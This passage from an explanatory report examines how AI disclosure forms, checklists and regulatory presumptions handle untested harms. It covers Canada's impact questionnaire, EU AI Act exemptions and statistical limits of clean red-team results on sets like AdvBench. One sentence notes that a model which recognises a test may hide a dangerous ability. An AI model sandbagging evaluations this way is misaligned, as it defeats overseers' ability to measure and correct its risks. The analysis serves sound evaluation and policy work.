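A high score here is bad, unlike in the transparency index. The department divides its score by 169 to get a percentage, which determines the system's impact level. Level I (little or no impact) runs up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75%, and Level IV (very high impact) covers anything above 75%. Systems at higher levels have stricter requirements, such as more demanding peer review and more human involvement in decisions.

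The measures to reduce risk are scored separately, out of 77. If a department gets at least 80% of those points, it can deduct 15% from its raw score; otherwise, it deducts nothing.

Suppose a department's system has a raw score of 98, which is 58% of the maximum and puts it at Level III. If the department gets 61 points for its safeguards, or 79% of those available, the system stays at Level III. One more point would bring the safeguards score above 80%, which would reduce the system's score to 83.3, or 49% of the maximum, and move it down to Level II. A single answer about safeguards, given by the officials who would have to meet the requirements, can therefore change which requirements apply.

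The weights also allow low scores in one area to offset high scores in another. The 20 questions on impact cover people's rights, health and finances, and whether the effects of a decision are reversible. A system that scored the maximum on all 20 and nothing elsewhere would reach only 31%, which is Level II, "moderate impact". A real system would score some points in other areas, but it could not rise above Level II without them. Questions about data, for example, can add more points than questions about harm to people.

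According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the Treasury Board set the points for each question by judging its importance relative to the others, and added points where a system uses personal data. The Institute also warns that putting numbers on AI risk has its own problems.

Officials who do not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, since the department gets no credit for a measure it cannot confirm. But it is hard to defend for questions about risk, because a department that has looked into its system less carefully can end up at a lower impact level.

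Departments fill in the questionnaire when they start designing a system and again before they put it to use. They must publish the final version on a government website, in English and French, and update it when the system's functions or scope change. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a system that helps staff prioritize active claims. Under an earlier version of the questionnaire, the system had a raw score of 30, which put it at Level I. At that level, the department did not need a peer review or a public notice. The 20-page document includes written explanations, so readers can see more than the score.

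### Self-assessment in Britain and in health care

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) drafted a checklist for businesses that develop or use AI. According to DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2024), it was for assessing how a business manages AI, not the AI products themselves. A company could therefore have answered yes to every question and still sold a harmful system.

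DSIT's *AI Management Essentials tool* is a questionnaire covering ten subjects. Many questions have yes-or-no answers, while others offer a choice such as "for all", "for some" or "not for any" of the company's systems. A company that assesses the risks of two of its three hundred systems would answer "for some", as would one that assesses all but two. Some answers let a company skip questions. For example, a company that says it has no written AI policy skips the four follow-up questions about policy quality.

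Some of the questions are precise, such as whether the company keeps a record of its AI systems. Others rely on the judgement of the company, which has the most reason to be lenient. For example, it has to decide whether it takes "appropriate" security measures and whether it responds to concerns in a "timely" manner. DSIT suggests 72 hours as a non-binding rule of thumb for "timely", which makes that question easier to answer honestly.

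DSIT received 65 responses to its consultation and considered making the checklist a requirement for companies that sell AI to the government. Most respondents liked the idea, but they pointed out that someone would have to audit the answers, and that businesses using another company's model often cannot see how it was trained and so could not answer questions about its data. The government decided in its response, DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2026), not to publish the final checklist or require it of suppliers. It plans simpler guidance for small and medium-sized businesses instead.

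The Coalition for Health AI's *Responsible AI Checklist (RAIC) for Health AI* (2024), for teams that develop medical AI or introduce it in hospitals, handles evidence better. The coalition surveyed its members about what to include, and kept considerations that at least half rated extremely important or that emerged as extremely important from a second round of discussion. A reporter collects evidence for each item, and a separate reviewer records whether the evidence is there and whether the team has met the criterion, choosing from yes, no, partial and not applicable. The reviewer may work for the same organisation, though the coalition prefers that teams also get an outside review.

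In a worked example, the item is whether the team compared patients' outcomes across social and demographic groups. The reporter writes that emergency admissions have fallen overall since the hospital introduced the tool, but that Black patients have more admissions after discharge than other patients at the same risk threshold. On a strict yes-or-no reading, the team has met the criterion because it made the comparison. The reviewer marks it "partial", asks how the team chose the threshold, and records the worse outcomes for Black patients in a separate column. Without that column, a reader who saw a yes would know that the team had checked for unequal outcomes, but not that it had found them.

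The health checklist has weaknesses too. Some items combine several questions. One requires a single answer about legal and ethical considerations for patient safety, with examples that range from drug and device regulation to lawsuits and informed consent. The checklist is mainly a tool for the teams themselves, so patients may never see the answers. The coalition does not intend it as a pass-or-fail test.

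### Evidence that checklists work

The best-known evidence comes from surgery. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which include confirming the patient's identity and counting the instruments. The surgical team goes through the checklist aloud in three stages: before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating theatre.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports results from eight hospitals in eight cities around the world, covering 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%. These are large effects for a cheap measure, but the study had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so other improvements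 at the same time could explain some of the change. The staff also knew that researchers were watching, which may have affected the results.

*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) studied the adoption of checklists across a whole province. It compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital started using a checklist. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance, and the complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%. A modest benefit is still possible, since the range of uncertainty for deaths included a reduction of about a fifth, but an effect as large as the one in the eight hospitals is very unlikely in Ontario.

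There are several possible reasons for the difference. Ontario's hospitals had lower death rates to begin with, which left less room for improvement. The eight hospitals in the earlier study had volunteered and received help introducing the checklist, while Ontario's hospitals were responding to a provincial policy. Ontario also required hospitals to publish how often they used checklists, and they reported very high rates, but a hospital can report a checklist as completed even if staff rushed through it or filled it in afterwards. This last explanation matters most for AI disclosure, because developers face the same temptation, but the study could not show which explanation was right.

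Research on AI checklists has mostly examined what people think of them. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio and colleagues (2020) worked with 48 people who build AI systems to design a fairness checklist. Participants said fairness work often depended on individual employees who cared about it. They thought a checklist could make this work a normal part of the job and make it easier for employees to raise concerns. They also worried that colleagues would treat it as a formality, especially if the company did not give them time to act on what they found. The study is better evidence about how to design a checklist than about whether it works, because it did not test whether teams with the checklist built fairer systems.

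The transparency index offers some evidence that a checklist can prompt companies to publish more. Besides the new disclosures in 2024, Wan and colleagues cite an earlier study of 16 companies that had made voluntary security commitments to the US government. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they protected their models from theft. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described such measures, in some cases because the index included a question about them. The comparison is rough because the two groups of companies differ.

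### The case for and against

The main advantage of a checklist is that it makes companies easier to compare. A regulator can use one to see which of thirteen companies did not test for a harm, whereas with system cards the regulator would have to read each one and notice that the topic was missing. A checklist also makes it easier to catch a lie. "Yes, we tested for emotional dependence before release" is specific enough to be proved false, unlike "We take user wellbeing seriously", and a regulator or court can punish a false answer if the law provides for it.

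Checklists are easy to read and can be easy for companies to fill in. Checking the answers takes more work, and the 2025 index took its team a year. Automation may help. The AI agent found information that the researchers had missed on about 13 indicators per company, but it missed information that they had found on about eight. It also brought back irrelevant material, so experts still had to check its work.

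The usual objection is that companies will do only the minimum needed to earn a yes. The developer of the invented assistant could send a five-question survey to 20 users the week before release and claim to have tested for emotional dependence. A stricter rule could require a minimum number of users and a recognised method, but the checklist's author would have to write such a rule for every harm, and there is no settled method of testing for dependence. Bommasani and colleagues also warn that companies can use transparency to persuade the public that they are responsible, or to argue against stronger regulation.

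Checklists also become outdated. The 2025 edition of the index replaced more than half of its questions because the technology and the companies had changed. Keeping the old questions would have made the scores easier to compare with 2024 but left out newer concerns, such as how companies use synthetic training data. Publishing a separate score for the unchanged questions next to the new total can also make editions easier to compare, but the 2025 edition kept only nine questions unchanged, too few for a separate score.

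## Harms that were not measured: what "no", "unknown" and a blank tell the reader

Suppose a tutoring company asks an AI developer whether its assistant makes students emotionally dependent, and the developer ticks "no". The developer may have followed 5,000 students for a year and seen no sign of dependence, surveyed 20 users after a week, or never looked. The tutoring company can't tell which from the answer, and only the year-long study would give it much reassurance.

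A more careful form offers a separate answer for each situation:

| Answer | What the developer did | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Tested, not found | Ran a test that would probably have caught the harm at a stated rate | The harm is probably rarer than that rate |
| Tested, inconclusive | Ran a test that could easily have missed the harm | Little more than before the test |
| Not tested | Ran no test, though it could have | Nothing about the harm |
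| Not testable | Could not run a useful test, because the law forbids it or the harm is too rare | Nothing about the harm, though outsiders can check the reason |
| Not applicable | Showed that the system cannot cause the harm | The harm will not occur unless the system changes |

"Not applicable" needs a strong justification because readers will then disregard the harm. An assistant that produces only text cannot generate abusive images, so the answer is correct for that harm until the developer adds an image tool. "Not testable" needs a reason too. US developers have a legal one for images of child sexual abuse, which they may not deliberately generate. The lack of a settled method for measuring emotional dependence is a weaker reason, since a developer could choose a definition, publish it and test against it.

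A blank could stand for any of the five answers, or for a question skipped by accident. In Reuel and colleagues' audit of published AI test results, the median benchmark had documentation for only 10.7% of the fields in their record. Many of those blanks mean only that the software found no published information, because the people who ran the tests never had to fill in the record. Blank fields in the US government's inventory of its own AI uses are just as hard to interpret.

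Medicine has stricter rules about missing evidence. The European Commission's guideline on product information for medicines requires a company to disclose if nobody has studied how a drug interacts with others, if those interactions were studied only in adults, or if there are no data on fertility. If the company cannot estimate how often a side effect occurs, it may in exceptional cases list the frequency as "not known". It must not claim that the drug lacks a particular side effect or call the drug "well tolerated". Under a similar rule, the developer of the assistant would have to state that it had not studied emotional dependence, and could not call the product safe for students.

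### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a developer runs *n* tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, each test has a probability of 1 − *p* of passing, and all of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0, to one decimal place. For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends it for studies of more than 30 people.

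After 3,000 tests with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. For a service that handles 10 million conversations a day, that would mean up to 10,000 failures daily.

The result is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower or zero. Drug regulators also use the rule to assign frequencies to side effects that appear only after a medicine goes on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make a side effect look more frequent than it is. If nobody in a trial of 300 people had the side effect, the limit would be 1 in 100, which is where the European category "common" begins.

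Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this reasoning to eight widely used sets of AI safety tests. A clean result on AdvBench, a set of 520 adversarial prompts, is consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A clean result on the largest set, which has 2,100 questions, would lower that upper limit to 0.14%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 2,995 tests, more than any of the eight sets contains. A limit of 1% takes 299, and seven of the sets have that many. Most of the sets are therefore large enough to check for common harms, but all are too small to rule out rare ones. A model that fails once in every 1,000 prompts would still get a clean result on AdvBench 59% of the time.

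The rule of three holds only under several assumptions, and AI tests often break them.

The tests must be independent. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one of them well will probably handle the others well too. Kaur gives a standard correction, which divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average size of a group of similar prompts and *ρ* is the correlation within a group. If the 3,000 tests came in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, they would count as about 880 independent tests. The limit would then rise from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%, or 34,000 failures a day.

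The tests must also resemble real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This criticism is weaker than it seems, because the real queries came from ordinary users and adversarial tests are meant to imitate attackers. Nobody has published a large collection of real attacks to compare them with. Still, a clean result puts no limit on failures in use unless there is reason to think the test prompts resemble real ones.

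The rule assumes that the testers notice every failure. If they catch only 40%, the limit after 3,000 clean tests is 0.25%, or 25,000 failures a day. The system must also stay the same as the one tested. For example, a result for a model with its filters on would not have applied to Anthropic's feedback platforms during the eleven months when the filters were off.

Testers also have to decide what counts as one test, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling (2026)* found that estimated failure rates could start near zero after a few samples and rise with more samples before levelling off. Even at the setting that makes a model's output least random, about 5.5% of answers failed. A developer that tries each prompt once can therefore miss failures that users will encounter. Kaur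 found a related problem in Anthropic's card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt but did not report how many were bad, so readers cannot calculate how often a user would see a bad response.

The number of incidents a developer reports depends on its definition of failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing (2026)* calculates expected incidents by multiplying the number of queries by the failure rate, using three definitions of failure. The strictest covers only harmful answers, a broader one adds any failure to refuse, and the broadest adds gibberish. A developer that reports only the strictest count can report no failures even though its model answers requests it should have refused.

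Some harms are too rare for this kind of testing. Kaur takes 100,000 tests as a practical ceiling. If a model passes all of them, the odds that it has a given failure rate rather than half that rate fall by at least half only if the given rate is about 1.4 in 100,000 or higher. At 1 in 100,000, a service with 10 million conversations a day would have 100 failures daily. Kaur does not claim that help with weapons is this rare, since nobody has good figures. Kaur recommends that developers who suspect a harm is rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000 say that clean tests cannot rule it out and publish the other evidence they rely on.

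### How far a weak test should move a reader

A small trial has the same weakness as a small set of prompts. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 30% chance that the assistant substantially helps novices with dangerous biology. The developer runs a trial with a 40% chance of detecting substantial help if it exists and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it does not. The trial detects no substantial help.

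Bayes' rule gives the chance that the assistant helps novices anyway. It is easiest to follow with 1,000 imaginary assistants, of which 300 help novices and 700 do not:

| | Trial finds help | Trial finds nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant helps novices | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Assistant does not | 35 | 665 | 700 |
| **Total** | 155 | 845 | 1,000 |

The trial detects no substantial help from 845 assistants, but 180 of them do help novices substantially. A negative result should therefore lower the expert's estimate from 30% to 180/845, or about 21%. A trial that detected substantial help 95% of the time would have lowered it to about 2%. A developer could write "no evidence of substantial help" on a form after either trial.

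A positive result from the weak trial would have raised the estimate to 77%, so a test can be good evidence when it finds a harm and poor evidence when it does not. A second negative result would lower the estimate only to about 15%, and only if the second trial was unlikely to miss the harm for the same reason as the first.

Readers can do this calculation only if they know how often the test catches the harm. Kaur recommends a positive control: running the same test on a model known to have the dangerous ability and reporting how often the test finds it. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report this figure. Even this figure can be too high, because a model that recognises a test may hide an ability that the control model showed.

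A high detection rate isn't enough either. A test that flags 90% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones is worthless, because its result doesn't help tell them apart. In Kaur's most encouraging calculation, skilled attackers succeed against 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign by such attackers is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary benchmark on which a dangerous model fails once per 1,000 prompts. The numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that developers would often learn more by improving a test than by lengthening it.

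### What it costs to find out

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026) ran what they describe as the largest and longest randomised trial of AI help for novices in a physical biology laboratory. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI models had no safety filters, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

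Participants attended 37 sessions on average, about 22,600 hours of paid time in total. The team also needed a secure laboratory, materials, staff, an ethics review and an advisory board that included national security experts.

The main question was how many people would complete three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI either cutting the completion rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

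Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of participants to finish without AI and 40% to finish with it. Far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would need more than 300 people in each group, over four times as many as took part.

If a form asked whether AI helped these novices, an answer of "no" would leave out that weakness and several signs of a benefit. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When the researchers combined the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74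 to 2.62.

"Yes" would overstate the evidence, since the combined estimate is compatible with no benefit and the researchers did that analysis only after seeing how few people had finished. It would be accurate to write that a modest benefit is more likely than none, and that an average gain of more than about 2.6 times is unlikely for these models and users. This is more useful than "inconclusive" alone because it gives readers a likely upper limit on the average gain.

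A different test can give a different answer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks (2026)* gave novices biology problems on a computer, and access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. Developers could answer "yes" by citing this study or "no" by citing the laboratory trial. The laboratory trial is closer to the real danger because people have to handle cells and equipment, but Hong and colleagues also left out hard parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. A form therefore has to record which test the developer used and what it found.

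The answer also goes out of date. The trial ended in August 2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026. Participants used models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, which several newer generations have replaced. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

### When a company says nothing

Companies often say nothing about a harm because finding out is expensive and the answer may be bad. Economists have a well-known argument that silence should not help them, because sensible readers will assume the worst. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of someone selling a box that holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows how many there are and may stay silent but may not lie. If the seller says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because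 a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume that the box is empty. Every seller with any apples therefore does best by stating the number. Paul Milgrom published a similar argument in the same year.

Economists call this unravelling. The best of the silent sellers disclose to avoid being mistaken for average, which lowers the average of those still silent. The best of those then have a reason to disclose, and this repeats down to the worst seller.

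Grossman makes strong assumptions: disclosure costs nothing, buyers can check it for free after the sale, sellers know what they are selling, and buyers reason correctly. Grossman contrasts facts anyone can check, such as the number of apples or the weight of a diamond, with a claim that a product will "make the buyer happy", which a third party cannot easily verify.

A small publishing cost is enough to stop the unravelling early. Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own score, earns one unit for every point readers credit it with, and pays 10 units to publish. Let *x* be the score at which a developer is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. Publishing earns it *x* − 10. If it stays silent, sensible readers credit it with the silent group's average, *x*/2. The two are equal when *x* is 20, so developers below 20 stay silent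 and the rest publish.

Suppose half the readers assume that a silent developer is average, with a score of 50, and the other half still reason correctly. A silent developer then gets (50 + *x*/2)/2, or 25 + *x*/4. Setting this equal to *x* − 10, which a developer at the cut-off gets by publishing, gives a cut-off of about 47, so nearly half the developers stay silent. Their true average is about 23, less than half the 50 that the mistaken readers assume. Even if publishing were free, developers below 33 would still stay silent.

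Developers with low scores can also hide among those that never tested. Suppose publishing is free and every reader reasons correctly, but half the developers have not tested and cannot prove it. Silence may then mean only that a developer did not test. The silent group consists of all the untested developers, whose average is 50, and the tested ones with low scores. By the same method, the cut-off is about 41, so a developer that tested and scored 30 can stay silent and be taken for one that never tested. It could not do so if a form also required each developer to state whether it had tested, and someone could check the answer.

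Experiments suggest that many readers are too trusting when information is withheld. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people played a game in which a sender had private information and decided whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders revealed good information and withheld bad information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average those expectations were correct. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

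This supports the calculation with credulous readers, since the players with something to hide gained from silence and knew that they did. A laboratory game is much simpler than choosing an AI product, and a professional buyer may be more suspicious than the average participant. But real buyers lack the feedback that the game could provide. A tutoring company rarely learns what a silent developer knew, so it has little chance to correct its assumptions. A column on the economics website VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". An easy way to do so is to print "not tested" where a developer would have left a blank.

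### Forms with an "unsure" answer

A form can also require people to act on what they do not know. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) proposed such a form to the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*. The form is for teams planning an AI project, and many of its questions can be answered yes, no or unsure.

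One question is whether the system will operate in a field that includes vulnerable groups who may be significantly or disproportionately affected. If the tutoring company answers "yes", the form generates a warning of a major risk factor and lists subjects for the later, fuller assessment. If it answers "no", nothing happens. If it is unsure, it should find out before continuing the project, with help from experts and affected people where appropriate, then revise its answer on the form.

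A department can benefit from not knowing an answer on Canada's questionnaire. Under the Council of Europe proposal, however, not knowing delays the project, so the team has a reason to find out quickly.

In another part of the form, the team rates how likely each of 40 harms is. "Unlikely" scores 1 and "very likely" scores 4. "Not applicable" scores 0, but the team may choose it only if it can claim with certainty that the risk does not apply. The total also includes scores for the gravity of the harm and the number of people affected. A catastrophic harm adds 4, and a system that could affect more than a million people adds 2. With both, the total is 7, which is "high" risk, even if the team rates the harm unlikely. The team then has to consult experts and affected people to confirm that the probability is low.

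The likelihood questions, however, have no "unsure" option. A team with no evidence about emotional dependence still has to pick a level, and readers cannot tell its guess from a measurement. Once a team revises an "unsure" answer to another question, the final form no longer shows how long the team was unsure or what changed its mind. Publishing dated versions would solve this.

### When "unknown" becomes a refuge

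One objection to an "unknown" option is that developers will use it to avoid publishing bad news. A developer that does this can even look candid, because it has admitted a gap.

Without the option to answer "unknown", a developer that had not tested for a harm would have to guess or leave a blank. This would not produce the missing evidence, and readers would know less than before. It would be better to discourage developers from answering "unknown", but not so strongly that they would rather give a false answer.

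A developer that answers "unknown" could be required to state why it does not know, what test would settle the question and by what date it will publish the result. The form would also show when the developer first answered "unknown", so that readers could tell a new question from one it had avoided for three years. If the deadline passed without a result, a regulator could presume the worst, as some rules do from the start.

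Limits on what the developer may say or do until it runs the test can also give it a commercial reason to run it. For example, it could lose the right to advertise the product as safe in the relevant respect, as with medicines, or have to keep the product away from the group most at risk.

A developer can escape heavier penalties by running a test too weak to find anything, so forms need a minimum standard for "tested, not found". Kaur proposes a reporting template that would make weak tests easier to spot. Developers would publish the number of independent tests, the number of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate, the detection rate on a positive control and the strongest claim that the result supports. Most of this takes little work to report, although a positive control takes more if the developer has not already run one. In a preliminary review of nine published documents from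 leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and tests.

The duty to find out also has to be proportionate to what a company can do. A small tutoring company cannot run an eight-week laboratory trial, and there is little sense in every customer of the same model repeating one. It could answer "not tested by us" and point to the developer's trial. It should still check for emotional dependence itself, since it is in regular contact with the students and can see how they use the product.

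### The invented assistant's three answers

With these answers available, the developer could complete its form like this:

| Harm | Answer | Evidence | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting output | Found | 12 of 20,000 random replies; true rate probably 3 to 10 in 10,000 | Repeat the count after each major update |
| Help for novices making biological weapons | Tested, inconclusive | 5 of 20 finished a stand-in task with the assistant, 3 of 20 without it | Run a larger trial, with about 80 people in each group |
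| Emotional dependence | Not tested | None | Define the harm, study 2,000 students and publish the result within six months |

The 40-person trial would usually fail to detect even a rise in the completion rate from 15% to 35%. A trial with 80 people in each group would detect that rise about four times in five, but it would still be too small to detect a modest benefit. The developer should state this limitation before the trial starts.

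For dependence, the developer could start from OpenAI's report of heightened emotional attachment in about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users. At that rate, a study of 2,000 students that detected every case would find about three on average, and would find none about 5% of the time. Finding none would therefore suggest that dependence is rarer among these students than attachment was among ChatGPT users. A study of 200 students would find none about three times in four, so the developer would have to mark that result "inconclusive".

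## Presumptions: treating a system as risky, or as compliant, until shown otherwise

When a developer answers "not tested", readers can see the gap, but the developer can leave it open for years. A presumption makes someone bear the consequences of that gap. For example, courts in many countries presume that a person who has been missing for seven years is dead. The family has to prove only the absence, because proving the death may be impossible, and the presumption is rebutted if the missing person reappears.

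A regulator could similarly presume that an AI system is risky. Lawmakers also use presumptions in developers' favour, to reward them for following a standard or publishing documents. Courts can use presumptions against companies that withhold evidence.

### The parts of a presumption

Take the rule suggested earlier for assistants that hold long personal conversations with students. A regulator would have to settle six things before using it:

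| Part | A possible choice |
|---|---|
| Trigger fact | Students use the assistant for more than 30 minutes a day on average |
| What the regulator presumes | The assistant carries a significant risk of emotional dependence |
| Who may rebut it | The developer or the tutoring company |
| Evidence needed | A study of students showing that fewer than 1 in 500 become dependent |
| Who decides | The regulator |
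| What the public sees | The rebuttal, the decision and the reasons for it |

The trigger should be easy to check and hard to dispute. The tutoring company can find the average time in its logs, whereas the two sides could argue for months about whether a product is "emotionally engaging". A precise trigger is also easy to dodge. The company could cut the average to 29 minutes. That would help students if long sessions cause dependence, but not if the cause is the assistant's memory for personal details.

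The last two choices matter most to outside readers. If the developer judges its own rebuttal and keeps the reasons private, it can set the presumption aside without outsiders noticing.

### When "risky" is the cheaper default

Suppose the regulator has to choose a default for a product that nobody has tested. Let *p* be the chance that the product is harmful, *F* the cost of a needless report and *M* the cost of a harm that a report would have prevented. Treating the product as risky wastes *F* if it is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. Treating it as safe costs *M* if it is harmful, so the expected cost is *pM*. "Risky" is the cheaper default when

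(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*, or *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If a needless report counts as a loss of 1 and a missed harm as a loss of 19, reporting a product gives the lower expected loss when its probability of being harmful is above 1/20, or 5%. If eight of 100 products are harmful, reporting all of them gives a loss of 92 from needless reports, while reporting none gives a loss of 8 × 19 = 152. If five are harmful, both policies give a loss of 95.

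*F* and *M* are hard to estimate, and the threshold is sensitive to both. A needless report creates paperwork, but it may also lead schools to drop a good tutoring product. If that raises *F* from 1 to 5, the threshold rises to about 21%. The calculation also assumes that a report prevents the harm. If it would prevent only a quarter of the harm, *M* falls to 4.75 and, with *F* still at 1, the threshold rises to about 17%. A stronger suspicion is therefore needed to justify a label that few people act on.

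The same 5% threshold also determines how strong a rebuttal has to be. In the earlier example about dangerous biology, a negative result from a weak trial lowered the expert's estimate only from 30% to about 21%, so the presumption would stand. The stronger trial lowered it to about 2%, which would rebut the presumption.

Five weak trials could also be enough. If all five were negative and independent of one another, the expert's estimate would fall to about 4%. But a developer could run ten trials and publish only the five most favorable, so the regulator would have to require the developer to announce every trial in advance.

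### Uses that EU law treats as high-risk

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists uses of AI that count as high-risk by default. They include screening job applicants, judging people's creditworthiness, marking students' work and assessing asylum claims. Developers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The US government similarly presumes that certain uses of AI by its own agencies are high-impact.

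The way out is in the European Commission's *Article 6*, part of its online edition of the Act. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, and the developer can rely on this if the system meets any of four conditions. The examples here are invented:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting essays by subject before a teacher marks them.
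- It improves the result of something a person has already done, such as the wording of a teacher's finished feedback.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as a teacher marking more harshly than usual. It must not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating essays before marking.

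None of these helps if the system profiles people, which broadly means automatically using personal data to evaluate them. A tutoring system that builds up a picture of each student's abilities would probably count.

These conditions concern what a system does, and a developer can meet one without evidence about harm. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the Commission's draft guidelines, explains that the list of conditions is exhaustive and that developers must read each one narrowly. But a developer that concludes its system meets a condition does not have to assess separately whether the system poses a significant risk. A system that meets none of the four conditions is still classified as high-risk, even if an excellent study shows that it is harmless.

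This makes the rule easy to apply, since nobody has to run a trial to find out whether software sorts essays or marks them. It also means that the rule produces little new evidence about unmeasured harms, such as emotional dependence. The tutoring assistant could become high-risk under EU law if the company used it to mark work, but not because students had long personal conversations with it.

The developer first decides whether its own system is high-risk. The law firm Freshfields calls this a self-declaration and notes that developers cannot avoid the high-risk category by splitting one system into several harmless-looking parts. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the developer markets it for almost any use and does not consistently rule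 those uses out. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the developer's examples or advertising promote them. For example, the developer of the chat assistant could not avoid the high-risk category by banning marking in its terms if its advertisements showed a teacher using the assistant to mark essays.

National authorities supervise these decisions. The guidelines are not binding, even in final form, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

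### Registration of exempted systems after 2026

A developer that claims the exemption must still register its system in the EU database but no longer has to summarize its reasons there.

The Commission had proposed to drop registration for these systems. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor advised against this because it would undermine accountability and public trust, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, restored the requirement, according to the legal briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), describes registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" and simplifies what developers must submit.

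The current form, in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, asks for the name and contact details of the developer and any representative, the system's trade name, its intended purpose, the condition that makes it exempt, and whether it is still on the market. Lawmakers deleted two items. One was "a short summary of the grounds" for treating the system as not high-risk, as worded in *Annex II*, an earlier version of the form published by the civil liberties group Statewatch. The other was the list of member states where the system is available.

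An entry for the essay-sorting software might therefore show that its developer relies on the "narrow procedural task" condition, without any explanation of why sorting essays is narrow or what happens to an essay in the wrong pile. Such entries are still useful, because a journalist could list every recruitment product whose developer claims the exemption and compare each claim with the company's advertising. If the Commission's proposal had passed, the journalist would not have known which companies to ask.

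The developer must also write a full assessment before putting the system on the market. National authorities can demand to see the assessment, but these provisions give the public no similar right.

The public will see less about some of the most sensitive uses. Developers of systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control register in a restricted part of the database. *Article 49*, which sets out the registration duty, does not include the exemption condition in the items required for these entries, so even the authorities with access have to look elsewhere for it. Developers of systems for critical infrastructure register at national level.

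No developer has to file an exemption yet, because the amendments postponed the start of the classification rules for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For some time, nobody will be able to count the exemptions or check how many were justified.

### Models above a compute threshold

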